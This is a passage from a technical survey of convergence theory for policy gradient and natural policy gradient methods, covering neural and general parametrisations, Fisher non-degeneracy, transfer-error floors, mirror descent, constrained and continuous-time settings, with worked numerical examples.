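The network therefore has to represent $h$, a ratio of visit probabilities, rather than the advantages. The shared-parameter problem with states $s_L$ and $s_R$ has its bad stationary point at $p=0.325$. With "always R" as the optimal policy, $h$ is larger for R than for L by 0.56 in $s_L$ and by 7.96 in $s_R$. One weight cannot produce both differences, and a wide network can only if $R$ is large enough.

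In this version of the algorithm, the scalar $\tau$ stays at 1 and each score can move by at most $R$, so the probability of every action stays above a constant times $e^{-2R}$. If each state has a single optimal action, the gap therefore stays above some positive constant for a fixed $R$. The extra condition, that the class contains $h+\phi\cdot\hat\theta$ at every iterate, must then eventually fail unless $R$ grows at least in proportion to $\log T$. The NPG version avoids this by raising $\tau$ at every update until it is about $\sqrt T$, so the policy can become nearly deterministic while the weights stay close to their initial values.

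Also in 2019, Liu and colleagues analysed neural versions of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), two widely used algorithms that limit how far each update moves the policy. They too showed convergence to the optimum at a $1/\sqrt T$ rate. Wang and colleagues note that the algorithms in this analysis fit the improved policy with several stochastic gradient steps per update, whereas neural NPG takes a single natural-gradient step.

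### The mean-field regime

The factor $1/\sqrt m$ makes the network nearly linear. If the factor is $1/m$, the output is an average over neurons, and moving every neuron by a small $\delta$ changes it by at most a constant multiple of $\delta$. The neurons must therefore move substantially to change the policy, so the features change too. Researchers call this the mean-field regime because, in the infinite-width limit, one can track the distribution of neuron weights instead of the individual neurons.

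*Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks* (Agazzi and Lu, 2020) analyses plain policy gradient with an entropy bonus in this regime, for continuous states and actions. The analysis assumes exact gradients and infinitesimal steps. Over any fixed training time, a sufficiently wide network follows a limiting differential equation for the distribution of weights. If the solution converges, its limit gives the optimal policy of the regularised problem.

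The reason is easiest to see with a single state, where the reward is $r(a)$ and the entropy bonus has strength $\tau$ (here not a score multiplier). Each neuron contributes an output weight times a feature $\phi(a;\omega)$. At a stationary point where the neurons cover all values of $\omega$,

$$\int\phi(a;\omega)\,\big(r(a)-\tau f(a)-V\big)\,\pi(a)\,da=0\quad\text{for every }\omega.$$

The bracketed term is the advantage in the regularised problem. It is orthogonal to every feature. Since linear combinations of features can approximate any square-integrable function, the advantage must be zero. The score $f$ is then $r/\tau$ plus a constant, which is optimal. A network with a few fixed features satisfies the equation only for those features, so the advantage can remain nonzero.

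Most of the proof shows that the neurons stay spread out. A continuous flow cannot, in finite time, open the gap in their distribution that would break this property. For the infinite-time limit, Agazzi and Lu show that near a suboptimal stationary point, some neurons enter a region where their output weights keep growing, which moves the network away from that point.

This argument does not require the action values to have a small norm in a fixed kernel class, but it assumes convergence, gives no rate and does not cover finite samples. In Agazzi and Lu's experiments, which used exact visitation distributions, networks of 800 neurons learned policies for a one-state problem and for a $100\times100$ grid of states and actions. The gap decreased monotonically in every run, though at different speeds. They had built the optimal action values from a network of five neurons, so the targets were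 easy to represent.

### The critic's error and the actor's error

When a critic supplies the values, the actor fits the critic's estimates and not the true advantages. In place of the best fit, Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Global Convergence of Natural Actor-Critic with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization*, add and subtract the critic's advantage $\hat A_t$ in the error term of the regret lemma:

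$$\mathrm{err}_t=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{d^\star,\pi^\star}\big[A^{(t)}-\hat A_t\big]}_{\text{critic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{d^\star,\pi^\star}\big[\hat A_t-w^{(t)}\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi^{(t)}\big]}_{\text{actor}}.$$

A better critic reduces the first term but not the second, which depends on whether the policy class can follow the critic.

In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the actor term vanishes as width grows because the actor and critic networks share an architecture and random initial weights. Both are then nearly linear in the same features, so the critic's weights solve the actor's regression almost exactly. The only remaining error due to width is the critic's, which also vanishes if the action values belong to the kernel class.

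Gaur and colleagues allow any smooth policy class and use a two-layer ReLU critic. They train the critic by convex optimisation. On a finite data set, each neuron is on for some subset of the inputs and linear on that subset, so the algorithm can assign a weight vector to each possible on-off pattern and solve a least-squares problem. There are too many patterns to list, so the algorithm samples some of them, at the cost of an error $\epsilon_{\tilde D}$. The error floor is

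$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\epsilon_{\rm bias}+\sqrt{\epsilon_{\rm approx}}+\epsilon_{\tilde D}\Big),$$

up to constants, where $\epsilon_{\rm bias}$ concerns the actor and $\epsilon_{\rm approx}$ the critic.

These two quantities are defined more strictly than those with the same names in Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, because they have to cover every bounded function under every distribution. As written, $\epsilon_{\rm bias}$ can't be small. The scores average to zero under the policy, so if the target function is constant, any fit has an average error at least as large as that constant. The constant can equal the largest possible value, which makes the floor vacuous. The proof avoids this problem because it needs the condition only for the critic's advantages, which average to zero. But $\epsilon_{\rm bias}=0$ would still require the scores to fit every possible advantage function, so a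 small policy class has a large $\epsilon_{\rm bias}$ even on a problem where it would do well.

Two analyses from 2026 use deep critics. Naskar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs*, study problems in which the agent maximises its long-run average reward subject to a constraint on a second average. With $T$ environment steps, their bound on the average gap is of order

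$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\sqrt{\epsilon_{\rm bias}}+\sqrt{\epsilon_{\rm app}},$$

up to logarithms. The first error is the transfer error of the policy class, and the second is the error of the linearised critic on the current policy's own data.

The proof needs no density ratio to bound the effect of the critic's error under the comparator's distribution, because it assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is at least some $\mu_F>0$. In outline, if the scores have length at most $G$, a critic error of root mean square $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\rm app}}$ changes the gradient by at most $G\sqrt{\epsilon_{\rm app}}$. Inverting the Fisher matrix multiplies this by at most $1/\mu_F$, so the predicted advantages change by at most $G^2\sqrt{\epsilon_{\rm app}}/\mu_F$ on any distribution. The theorem allows an over-parametrised critic but not an over-parametrised actor, because the scores span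 at most $|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal A|-1)$ dimensions and the Fisher matrix is singular when the actor has more parameters than that.

Naskar and Aggarwal's main contribution is a way to train the critic with fewer samples. Known bounds on a neural critic's bias shrink slowly with the length of its training, and training it for a long time at every policy update would use up the samples. Their algorithm draws the training length at random, usually short and occasionally very long. It then reweights the difference between the results of that run and a run half as long, so that the estimate has the same expected value as the longest run. With $T=10^6$ and constants of 1, the critic trains for 784 steps per update on average and has the same bias as a run of 917,504 steps.

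Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, study agents that cannot observe the full state. The policy depends on a window of recent actions and observations, and the algorithm updates it exactly for every possible window, so the actor has no approximation error. The critic is a deep ReLU network. Its error comes from the linearisation, the network's limited ability to represent the action values, finite samples, and the truncated history.

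The allowed ball of weights must be large enough to contain a network that represents the values well, but the linearisation error grows with the ball's radius $R$. Huang and colleagues point out that their bound therefore need not improve with width alone. A universal approximation theorem guarantees that a good network exists, but not that it is close to the random initial weights. Their simplified bound assumes that the distance from the initial weights to a good network stays bounded as the width grows. This assumption plays the same role as Wang and colleagues' kernel class.

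| Analysis | Actor | Critic | What carries the critic's error to the comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | wide, two layers | wide, two layers | second moment of density ratios |
| Gaur and colleagues | any smooth class | two layers, convex training | largest density ratio over all policy sequences |
| Naskar and Aggarwal | limited number of parameters | wide, deep | $1/\mu_F$ |
| Huang and colleagues | exact table | wide, deep | second moment of density ratios |

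### How realistic the premises are

Apart from the shift by the initial network, the assumption of one kernel class for all policies holds if the rewards and transition probabilities themselves have the integral form. The problem is then a linear Markov decision process with infinitely many features, so the theorem requires the linear structure to have bounded norm rather than low dimension.

The assumption that the kernel class contains $Q^\pi$ can easily fail when transitions are deterministic. Suppose the state $s\in[0,1]$ never changes, and one action has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. If a policy takes the rewarded action only when $s>\tfrac12$, its action values jump by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ at $s=\tfrac12$, which is 9 at $\gamma=0.9$. Functions in the kernel class are continuous, so this $Q^\pi$ is not in the class. A steep but continuous policy has continuous action values, but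 their norm grows with the steepness, and NPG makes policies steeper as it trains.

The assumption about thin slabs excludes finite state spaces. If a single state-action pair has positive probability, arbitrarily thin slabs through it have at least that probability. Huang and colleagues prove their linearisation bound for finite spaces, with high probability over the initial weights, so this restriction isn't essential to the tangent-kernel argument.

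The proofs require the weights to move so little that the gradient features stay close to their random initial values. A network in this regime does not learn features suited to the task, and its advantage over a small log-linear class comes from its very large number of random features. Agazzi and Lu emphasise that mean-field networks are known to be much more expressive, but their result gives no convergence rate.

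With $T=100$ updates and $R=2$, the sufficient width is of order $10^{15}$ neurons for neural NPG and $10^{21}$ for plain policy gradient. In Naskar and Aggarwal's theorem, the width is proportional to the number of environment steps, so a million steps require hidden layers of about a million neurons and weight matrices with about $10^{12}$ entries. Huang and colleagues' analysis requires a width of at least $N^2$ for $N$ interactions, and a width of order $10^{12}$ for a mean squared critic error of 0.01, even when the input has few dimensions. In Yang and colleagues' bound for a value-based method, the term due to finite width shrinks like $m^{-1/12}$, so reducing it by a factor of 10 takes $10^{12}$ times as many neurons.

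These widths are sufficient but not necessary, and they are stated without constants. Small networks may fit well the values that arise in practice, but the theorems give no useful bound on the approximation error at practical widths.

### An experiment with the infinite-width kernel

St-Arnaud and colleagues derive a closed-form kernel solution for the action values of an infinitely wide ReLU network trained on successive batches of data. They use it in place of a network in Q-learning, which learns action values and acts on them without a separate policy network. They test it on an $8\times8$ grid where the agent has to pick up a key and open a door to reach the goal, with extra rewards for the intermediate steps. The training loss rose whenever new data arrived and then quickly returned to almost zero, so the kernel could follow targets that change during training.

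They also use the closed-form solution to choose what to explore. An optimisation solver searches all valid state-action pairs for those with extreme predicted values and adds them to the data for deep Q-learning and a variant that uses a softmax. After 1,000 learning steps, the average scores were as follows.

| Algorithm | Without the solver | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 0.00 | 0.10 |
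| Softmax variant | 0.74 | 1.02 |

The standard deviations for the softmax variant are 0.24 and 0.22, nearly as large as the difference between its two scores. The kernel's predictions were thus useful for choosing data in a small deterministic problem, but the experiment did not use a policy gradient. The loss covers only stored data, so it gives little information about the transfer error.

St-Arnaud and colleagues also warn that the kernel matrix can become badly conditioned for large data sets, and suggest solving the resulting equations with iterative refinement or higher-precision arithmetic. This numerical problem comes from a small $\lambda_{\min}$, which also makes $W$ large in the exact fit.

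## General differentiable policies

The regret lemma applies to a whole run of natural policy gradient (NPG) updates. For differentiable policies with well-behaved scores, the performance difference lemma also gives a bound at a single parameter vector. This bound relates the optimality gap to the gradient norm regardless of which algorithm produced the parameters, so it applies to plain gradient ascent as well as NPG.

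### Gradient domination with a bias term

Write $J(\theta)=V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)$, and let $\nu^\star$ be the comparator's visitation distribution over state-action pairs. Up to notation, the premises are those of Feng, Wei and Chen (2024), in *Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient with Hessian-aided Momentum Variance Reduction*:

- **Bounded score.** The score function has length at most $G$ for every state, action and $\theta$.
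- **Lipschitz score.** This is the $\beta$-smoothness condition of the regret lemma.
- **Bounded transfer error.** Let $w_\theta=(1-\gamma)F(\theta)^{-1}\nabla J(\theta)$ be the best fit on the current policy's data. For every $\theta$, its mean squared error on the comparator's data is at most $\epsilon_{\rm bias}$.
- **Fisher non-degeneracy.** The smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix $F(\theta)$ is at least a constant $\mu>0$ for every $\theta$.

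The derivation takes three steps.

1. By the performance difference lemma, $1-\gamma$ times the gap is the average of $A^{\pi_\theta}$ over $\nu^\star$. Adding and subtracting the fit splits it into
$$\mathbb E_{\nu^\star}\big[A^{\pi_\theta}-w_\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]+\mathbb E_{\nu^\star}\big[w_\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big].$$
2. An average is at most the root mean square, so the first part is at most $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\rm bias}}$.
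3. The second part is at most $G\|w_\theta\|$. Inverting $F$ lengthens a vector by a factor of at most $1/\mu$, so $\|w_\theta\|\le(1-\gamma)\|\nabla J(\theta)\|/\mu$.

Dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives

$$V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)-J(\theta)\le\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_{\rm bias}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac G\mu\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|.$$

This inequality is a form of gradient domination with an error floor. The corresponding inequality under the direct parametrisation had no floor because the policy class was complete, and it had a mismatch coefficient in place of $G/\mu$. Here the change of distribution enters through the transfer error instead.

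The shared-parameter problem with states $s_L$ and $s_R$ gives an example of the floor. At the stationary point $p=0.325$ the gradient is zero, so $w_\theta=0$ and the transfer error is the mean squared advantage on the comparator's data. The comparator "always R" visits $s_L$ and $s_R$ with weights 0.12 and 0.88, and the advantage of R is −0.344 in $s_L$ and 0.668 in $s_R$. The transfer error is therefore 0.407, and the bound is $\sqrt{0.407}/0.2=3.19$. The true gap is 2.73, so the floor here reflects a real shortfall in the policy's performance.

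Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm with General Parameterization*, write that Fisher non-degeneracy implies gradient domination and so leaves no suboptimal stationary points. The example shows that this also requires zero transfer error. The Fisher matrix at $p=0.325$ is the single number $p(1-p)=0.22$, well away from zero, and the point is the worst policy in the class. (Their own floor is $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\rm bias}}$ without the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, because they divide the advantage by $1-\gamma$ before measuring the fit.)

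### From stationary points to global guarantees

The Lipschitz premise plays no part in the inequality. Its job is to make $J$ smooth, with a constant $L$ that Feng and colleagues give as $(G^2+\beta)/(1-\gamma)^2$. The argument behind the $1/t$ rate for softmax ascent then carries over. If $x_t$ is the amount by which the gap exceeds the floor after $t$ updates of plain gradient ascent, with exact gradients and step size $1/L$, then

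$$x_t\le\frac{2LG^2}{\mu^2\,t}.$$

The bound holds for the last policy of the run.

With sampled gradients, most of a proof based on the inequality can come from older results. By 2020, many papers had analyzed how quickly stochastic policy-gradient methods make the gradient small, including variance-reduced methods, which reuse earlier samples to steady the gradient estimates. Those results did not establish how good the final policy was. *An Improved Analysis of (Variance-Reduced) Policy Gradient and Natural Policy Gradient Methods* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022; first appeared in 2020) did so for Fisher-non-degenerate policies by combining them with the analysis of NPG. A plain gradient step differs from the natural step $F^{-1}\nabla J$ by at most $(1+1/\mu)\|\nabla J\|$, so once an algorithm has made the gradient small, the error term in the NPG bound for using the wrong direction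 is small too. The proof uses the Fisher matrix, but the algorithm never computes it.

Ding, Zhang and Lavaei (2021), in *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient*, turned the argument into a general lemma that applies at each $\theta$ separately, and used it to analyse methods with momentum. Later papers call the property *relaxed weak gradient domination*. It is "relaxed" because of the bias term, and "weak" because the lower bound on the gradient is proportional to the gap. Under entropy regularisation, the bound is proportional to the square root of the gap, which is larger near the optimum. *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the same lemma to differentially private algorithms, which must limit how much any one person's data can affect the result.

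Feng and colleagues adapt the inequality to NPG by bounding the gap in terms of $\|F^{-1}\nabla J\|$, the length of the natural-gradient step. This removes the factor $1/\mu$ from the inequality, but the factor returns in the algorithm's guarantee because NPG has to estimate the step from samples. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) notes that Fisher non-degeneracy makes the least-squares problem for the step strongly convex, so an iterative solver converges to the solution geometrically.

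### Which policies are Fisher non-degenerate

Liu and colleagues' main example is a Gaussian policy with a fixed covariance and a mean that is linear in the parameters. For one real-valued action with mean $\phi(s)\cdot\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the Fisher matrix is

$$F(\theta)=\frac1{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi_\theta}_\rho}\big[\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top\big].$$

Liu and colleagues note that each state's contribution is independent of $\theta$, and positive definite if the feature matrix at that state has full row rank. This can happen only if the action has at least as many dimensions as there are parameters. With one real-valued action, each state contributes a matrix of rank one, and a positive $\mu$ has to come from the average over states, which does depend on the policy. The inequality $d^{\pi_\theta}_\rho\ge(1-\gamma)\rho$ gives a bound that holds for every $\theta$:

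$$\mu\ge\frac{1-\gamma}{\sigma^2}\,\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}\big[\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top\big]\Big).$$

With features $(1,s)$, starting states $s=\pm1$ equally likely, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.5$, this is 0.04. If every run starts at $s=1$, it is zero. What looks like a property of the policy class is therefore partly a condition on where runs start.

The standard example, a Gaussian policy, also violates the bounded-score premise, as Ding, Zhang and Lavaei acknowledge. Its score, $(a-\phi(s)\cdot\theta)\,\phi(s)/\sigma^2$, is unbounded in $a$. The inequality still holds, because step 3 can use the root mean square of the score's length on the comparator's data in place of $G$. Proving smoothness also requires only bounds on averages. Feng and colleagues remark that bounds on the mean squared score under the current policy would suffice for that step, but that their variance-reduction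 argument requires the pointwise bound.

Neural policies rarely satisfy the Fisher premise as stated. If a hidden neuron's output weights are zero, its input weights have no effect on the policy, so the score entries for those input weights are zero and $F$ is singular. Any network that trains both layers has such parameter vectors, so no constant $\mu>0$ works for all of $\mathbb R^d$. The premise can hold at most on a restricted set of parameters.

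For the tabular softmax, the transfer error is zero whenever the fit is exact, but the Fisher matrix is singular at every $\theta$ because each state has one redundant parameter. Fixing one score per state removes the redundancy, but the smallest eigenvalue still goes to zero as the policy approaches a deterministic one. For example, with a single state, two actions and one free score, $F=p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of the actions, so $F$ goes to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Ding, Zhang and Lavaei identify this problem, and Fatkhullin, Barakat and colleagues (2023) warn about it in *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods*.

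This problem also arises with parameterizations other than the softmax. Suppose there are finitely many actions and in every state the best action beats the next best by at least $\Delta>0$ in optimal action value. Let $p_s$ be the probability that a policy plays the best action in state $s$.

1. Scores average to zero under the policy, so the score of the best action has length at most $G(1-p_s)/p_s$. The mean squared length of the score in state $s$ is then at most $2G^2(1-p_s)$.
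2. The trace of $F$ is the mean squared length of the score, and with $d$ parameters it is at least $d\mu$. Averaged over the policy's visits, $1-p_s$ is therefore at least $d\mu/(2G^2)$.
3. Each suboptimal action costs at least $\Delta$, so by the performance difference lemma every policy in the class has a gap of at least $d\mu\Delta/\big(2(1-\gamma)G^2\big)$ to the optimal policy.

If the premises hold on all of $\mathbb R^d$, gradient ascent makes the gradient arbitrarily small, and the domination inequality then forces

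$$\sqrt{\epsilon_{\rm bias}}\ge\frac{d\mu\Delta}{2G^2}.$$

In such problems, bounded Lipschitz scores, uniform Fisher non-degeneracy and zero transfer error cannot all hold at once.

### A softmax class said to satisfy every premise

Naskar and Aggarwal, whose theorem for neural critics uses all four premises, offer a class meant to satisfy them, the tabular softmax with one fixed score per state and with action and state probabilities bounded away from zero. As a set of policies, this class does have an exact fit and a valid $\mu$. The fit is exact because the remaining scores still span every function that averages to zero in each state. For a vector $v$ of weights in one state, $v^\top F_sv$ is the variance of $v$ under the policy, with weight zero on the action whose score is fixed. This variance is at least $p_{\min}^2\|v\|^2$ if every action has probability at least $p_{\min}$. Multiplying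 by the smallest state probability gives a valid $\mu$.

However, the lower bound on probabilities restricts the policy parameters to a bounded set, and the algorithm never projects them back onto it. For example, consider a single state where $a_1$ earns 1 and $a_2$ earns 0, with no constraint and with exact gradients. If $p$ is the probability of $a_1$, the gradient and the Fisher matrix $F$ both equal $p(1-p)$, so the natural gradient is 1 at every update. The theorem sets the step size to $1/\sqrt K$ for $K$ updates. With $K=10{,}000$ and a uniform start, $F$ falls below 0.01 after 459 updates and is below $10^{-43}$ after all 10,000.

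Projecting the score back whenever $F$ would drop below 0.01 does not make the claim hold. The best remaining policy plays $a_1$ with probability 0.99, so the gap never falls below 0.01, but the theorem's floor for this class is zero. Without projection, the average gap over the run is about 0.007, in line with the theorem's rate even though its Fisher premise fails. The tabular analysis of NPG explains this, since it needs no lower bound on $F$.

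Entropy regularisation can make it possible to prove such a bound instead of assuming it, as Chen and colleagues do for log-linear policies, but the method then converges to the optimum of the regularised objective.

### A Gaussian policy with a floor but no gap

Transfer error can also be large where nothing is wrong with the policy class. Let there be one state and a single decision ($\gamma=0$). The policy draws its action from $N(\theta,\sigma^2)$ with $\sigma$ fixed, the reward is $-(a-c)^2$, and the comparator is $N(c,\sigma^2)$, the best policy in the class. Write $m=c-\theta$ for the distance still to go and $x=a-\theta$. Then

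$$J(\theta)=-(m^2+\sigma^2),\qquad \nabla J=2m,\qquad F=\frac1{\sigma^2},\qquad A(a)=2mx+\sigma^2-x^2.$$

The gap is $m^2$. The score is $x/\sigma^2$, and the best fit reproduces the term $2mx$ exactly, leaving the residual $\sigma^2-x^2$. On the comparator's data, $x$ has mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, so $\mathbb E[x^2]=m^2+\sigma^2$ and $\mathbb E[x^4]=m^4+6m^2\sigma^2+3\sigma^4$. Expanding the square gives

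$$\epsilon_{\rm bias}(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[(\sigma^2-x^2)^2\big]=m^4+4m^2\sigma^2+2\sigma^4.$$

For $\sigma=1$, the gradient term of the inequality contains the root mean square score on the comparator's data instead of $G$.

| Distance $m$ | True gap | Transfer error | Floor | Gradient term | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 34 | 5.83 | 8.94 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 2.65 | 2.83 | −1 |
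| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

At $m=0$ the policy equals the comparator, but the floor is still $\sqrt2\,\sigma^2$. Gradient ascent has no difficulty with this problem, since with step size 0.1 each update multiplies $m$ by 0.8 and the gap by 0.64. The floor comes from step 2 of the derivation, which replaces an average by a root mean square. The residual at $m=0$ is positive for actions near $c$ and negative for actions far from it, and the two cancel exactly. Before $m$ reaches 0, the residual's average is $-m^2$, which helps. The regret lemma keeps the sign of the error, so its bound would reflect both the cancellation and the negative average.

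In this example, rewards and scores are unbounded, and the transfer error grows like $m^4$, so no single $\epsilon_{\rm bias}$ bounds it for every $\theta$. The example illustrates the quantities but does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

The result depends on the comparator. When the comparator is the policy that always plays $c$, the best policy overall, the gap is $m^2+\sigma^2$ and the residual is $\sigma^2-m^2$. At $m=0$ the floor and the true gap are both $\sigma^2$, so the bound is exact. Mondal and Aggarwal call the error from $\epsilon_{\rm bias}$ unavoidable for any class that does not contain every policy. This is true in this case but not in general. For example, when the same action is best in every state, NPG approaches the optimum even in the incomplete class that uses one shared probability for all states.

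Training $\sigma$ as well removes the floor, because the residual is proportional to the score for $\log\sigma$, $x^2/\sigma^2-1$, and can be fitted exactly. The Fisher matrix is diagonal with entries $1/\sigma^2$ and 2, so it stays non-degenerate as the policy narrows toward always playing $c$. This is consistent with the result for finitely many actions, which relied on bounded scores. Here the score for the mean grows without limit at typical actions as $\sigma$ goes to zero, so the problem is an unbounded $G$ rather than a vanishing $\mu$.

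### Mirror descent with general parametrisations

The Fisher matrix appears because the analysis treats each update as a step in parameter space. *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (Alfano, Yuan and Rebeschini, 2023) instead treats each update as a step in policy space and uses the parametrised function only for regression.

They start from a mirror map $h$, a strictly convex function of a vector with one entry per action, whose gradient can take any value. It defines the Bregman divergence

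$$D_h(x,y)=h(x)-h(y)-\nabla h(y)\cdot(x-y),$$

which measures how far $h(x)$ lies above the tangent to $h$ at $y$. The parametrised function $f_\theta(s,a)$ can be a neural network or anything else. Each update has two parts.

1. Fit $f_{t+1}$ to the target $Q^{(t)}+\nabla h(\pi^{(t)})/\eta$.
2. In each state, map $\eta f_{t+1}$ back with the inverse of $\nabla h$, and take the probability vector nearest to the result in the divergence $D_h$.

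Let $\hat Q=f_{t+1}-\nabla h(\pi^{(t)})/\eta$ be the action values that the fit implies. Substituting the definitions shows that the new policy solves

$$\pi^{(t+1)}(\cdot\mid s)=\arg\max_p\Big\{\eta\sum_ap(a)\,\hat Q(s,a)-D_h\big(p,\pi^{(t)}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big\}.$$

The update is therefore an exact mirror-descent step with approximate action values, and the only error comes from the regression. With $h(p)=\sum_ap(a)\log p(a)$, the divergence is the KL divergence and the policy is a softmax of $\eta f$, which recovers the NPG update. With $h(p)=\tfrac12\|p\|^2$, the policy is the Euclidean projection of $\eta f$ onto the probability simplex. For two actions with $\eta f=(1.2,0.4)$, the softmax gives the first action probability 0.69 and the projection gives it 0.9. At $(1.5,0.4)$ the projection is deterministic, while the softmax would need infinite scores to be deterministic.

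This proof never differentiates $\pi_\theta$, so it needs no bounded or Lipschitz score and no $\mu$. However, its regression must reproduce the old policy as well as fit the new action values, whereas NPG carries the old policy forward in the old parameters and fits only the advantages. Reproducing the old policy adds no error for a log-linear softmax with matching features, but it can for a network. The comparison with $\pi^\star$ still averages the error over the states $\pi^\star$ visits, so a guarantee based on training data also needs a coverage coefficient. With geometrically growing step sizes, Alfano and colleagues obtain linear convergence up to a floor set by the regression error.

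### Constraints

For constrained problems, Dongsheng Ding and colleagues combine the expected reward $V_r$ and the expected utility $V_g$, which must reach a threshold $b$, in the Lagrangian

$$V_r^\pi(\rho)+\lambda\big(V_g^\pi(\rho)-b\big),\qquad\lambda\ge0,$$

raising it with natural-gradient steps in the policy and lowering it with gradient steps in the multiplier $\lambda$. For a fixed $\lambda$ this is, up to a constant, the value of an ordinary problem with reward $r+\lambda g$. The performance difference lemma and the domination inequality therefore apply unchanged.

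Strong duality holds over the space of all policies because both values are linear in the visitation distribution. If some policy $\bar\pi$ has a constraint value $V_g^{\bar\pi}$ that exceeds the threshold $b$ by $\xi>0$, the optimal multiplier satisfies $\lambda^\star\le\big(V_r^\star-V_r^{\bar\pi}\big)/\xi$. Duality also turns a bound on the penalised gap into a bound on the constraint violation. For any policy, $V_r^\star-V_r^\pi\ge-\lambda^\star[b-V_g^\pi]_+$, where $[x]_+=\max(x,0)$. If an algorithm guarantees $V_r^\star-V_r^\pi+C[b-V_g^\pi]_+\le\epsilon$ with $C\ge2\lambda^\star$, the violation is therefore at most $2\epsilon/C$.

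A constraint can raise the approximation-error floor, because the fit has to handle the advantage of $r+\lambda g$ for every multiplier $\lambda$ the algorithm may use. The best fit is linear in its target, so its root mean square residual is at most the residual for $r$ plus $\lambda$ times the residual for $g$. Suppose both residuals are 0.01 on the comparator's data, $\gamma=0.9$, and some policy satisfies the constraint with slack $\xi=0.5$. Values can reach 10, so the optimal multiplier $\lambda^\star$ may be as large as $10/0.5=20$. If the algorithm allows multipliers up to 40, the bound on the floor rises from 0.1 to 4.1. Constraints that are hard to satisfy strictly therefore amplify the approximation error in the worst case.

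On the other hand, the optimal policy may now be random. If $a_1$ gives reward 1 and utility 0, $a_2$ gives reward 0 and utility 1, and the average utility must be at least ½, the optimal policy plays each action half the time, where the Fisher matrix is largest. This helps only to a limited extent, because with one constraint some optimal policy randomises in at most one state.

### Continuous time

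Hernandez, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data*, extend the argument to systems that evolve continuously under random noise, such as a wheeled robot. Over a vanishingly short time, the choice of action does not affect the total reward, so $Q$ tends to $V$ and the usual advantage disappears. They therefore define the advantage as the gain from holding an action for a short time, divided by that time. The performance difference lemma then takes the same form, with the discount rate $\delta$ in place of $1-\gamma$ and a KL term from an entropy bonus of strength $\tau$.

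The algorithm fits the scores to an estimated advantage and updates $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta w$. The theorem bounds the regularised gap plus a multiple of the divergence between the optimal and current policies. This quantity shrinks by the factor $1-\eta\tau$ per update, down to a floor of

$$\frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\delta}+\frac{\varepsilon_2}{\tau\delta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ bounds the average errors of the critic and of the fit on the optimal policy's data. Positive and negative errors may cancel in these averages, as they did in the Gaussian example. The quantity $\varepsilon_2$ is a mean squared error on states and actions from the algorithm's own policies, and a weak entropy bonus magnifies it.

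Hernandez and colleagues choose their conditions to admit Gaussian policies. The score may grow quadratically with the state and action, provided the parameters stay in a compact set and the policies have enough finite moments. The Fisher condition is also milder, since it has to hold only along the run and only in the direction of each update.

Their example of what happens without it uses linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The policy is Gaussian with mean $ks$ and a fixed variance, and the two parametrisations are $k=\theta$ and $k=\theta_1+\theta_2^2$. Both describe the same policies, including the optimal one, and the fit is exact in both because of the entropy bonus. For the one-decision problem with reward $-(a-c)^2$, a bonus of strength $\tau=2\sigma^2$ adds $x^2-\sigma^2$ to the advantage, where $x$ is the action minus the policy's mean. This cancels the residual and also makes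 $N(c,\sigma^2)$ the best of all policies.

With $k=\theta$ the error falls at the predicted rate. With $k=\theta_1+\theta_2^2$ the Fisher matrix is singular everywhere, and the error levels off above zero even though $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ can be arbitrarily small. Moving $\theta$ by $u(-2\theta_2,1)$ leaves the policy unchanged to first order but raises $k$ by $u^2$. The regression does not constrain the component in this direction, so an exact fit may contain any amount of it, and each update then adds a small drift that the next one only partly corrects. The resulting error shrinks in proportion to the step size. The minimum-norm fit, which is the pseudoinverse update of ordinary NPG, has no component in this direction and avoids the drift.

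## How many samples are needed

The bounds for sampled natural policy gradient (NPG) contain the excess risk $\epsilon_{\rm stat}$, which shrinks with more data at a rate that depends on how the algorithm collects the data and solves its regression. Sample-complexity results count the samples needed to bring the gap to at most $\epsilon$ above the error floor. More data does not lower this floor. In the nearly linear problem with a model error of 0.0001, for example, the floor for Q-NPG was about 1.5. With that floor, a method that needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples uses 100 times as many at $\epsilon=0.01$ as at $\epsilon=0.1$, but the guaranteed gap falls only from 1.6 to 1.51.

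### Random stopping and the inner loop

The two-phase sampler of Agarwal and colleagues must be able to start a run from a state-action pair drawn from $\nu$ and end it at any time.

1. Start from $\nu$ and follow the current policy. At every step, continue with probability $\gamma$. Otherwise stop and keep the current pair $(s,a)$. The kept pair then follows the policy's visitation distribution.
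2. Continue from the kept pair, ending the run after each reward with probability $1-\gamma$. Add up the rewards without discounting and call the sum $\hat Q$.

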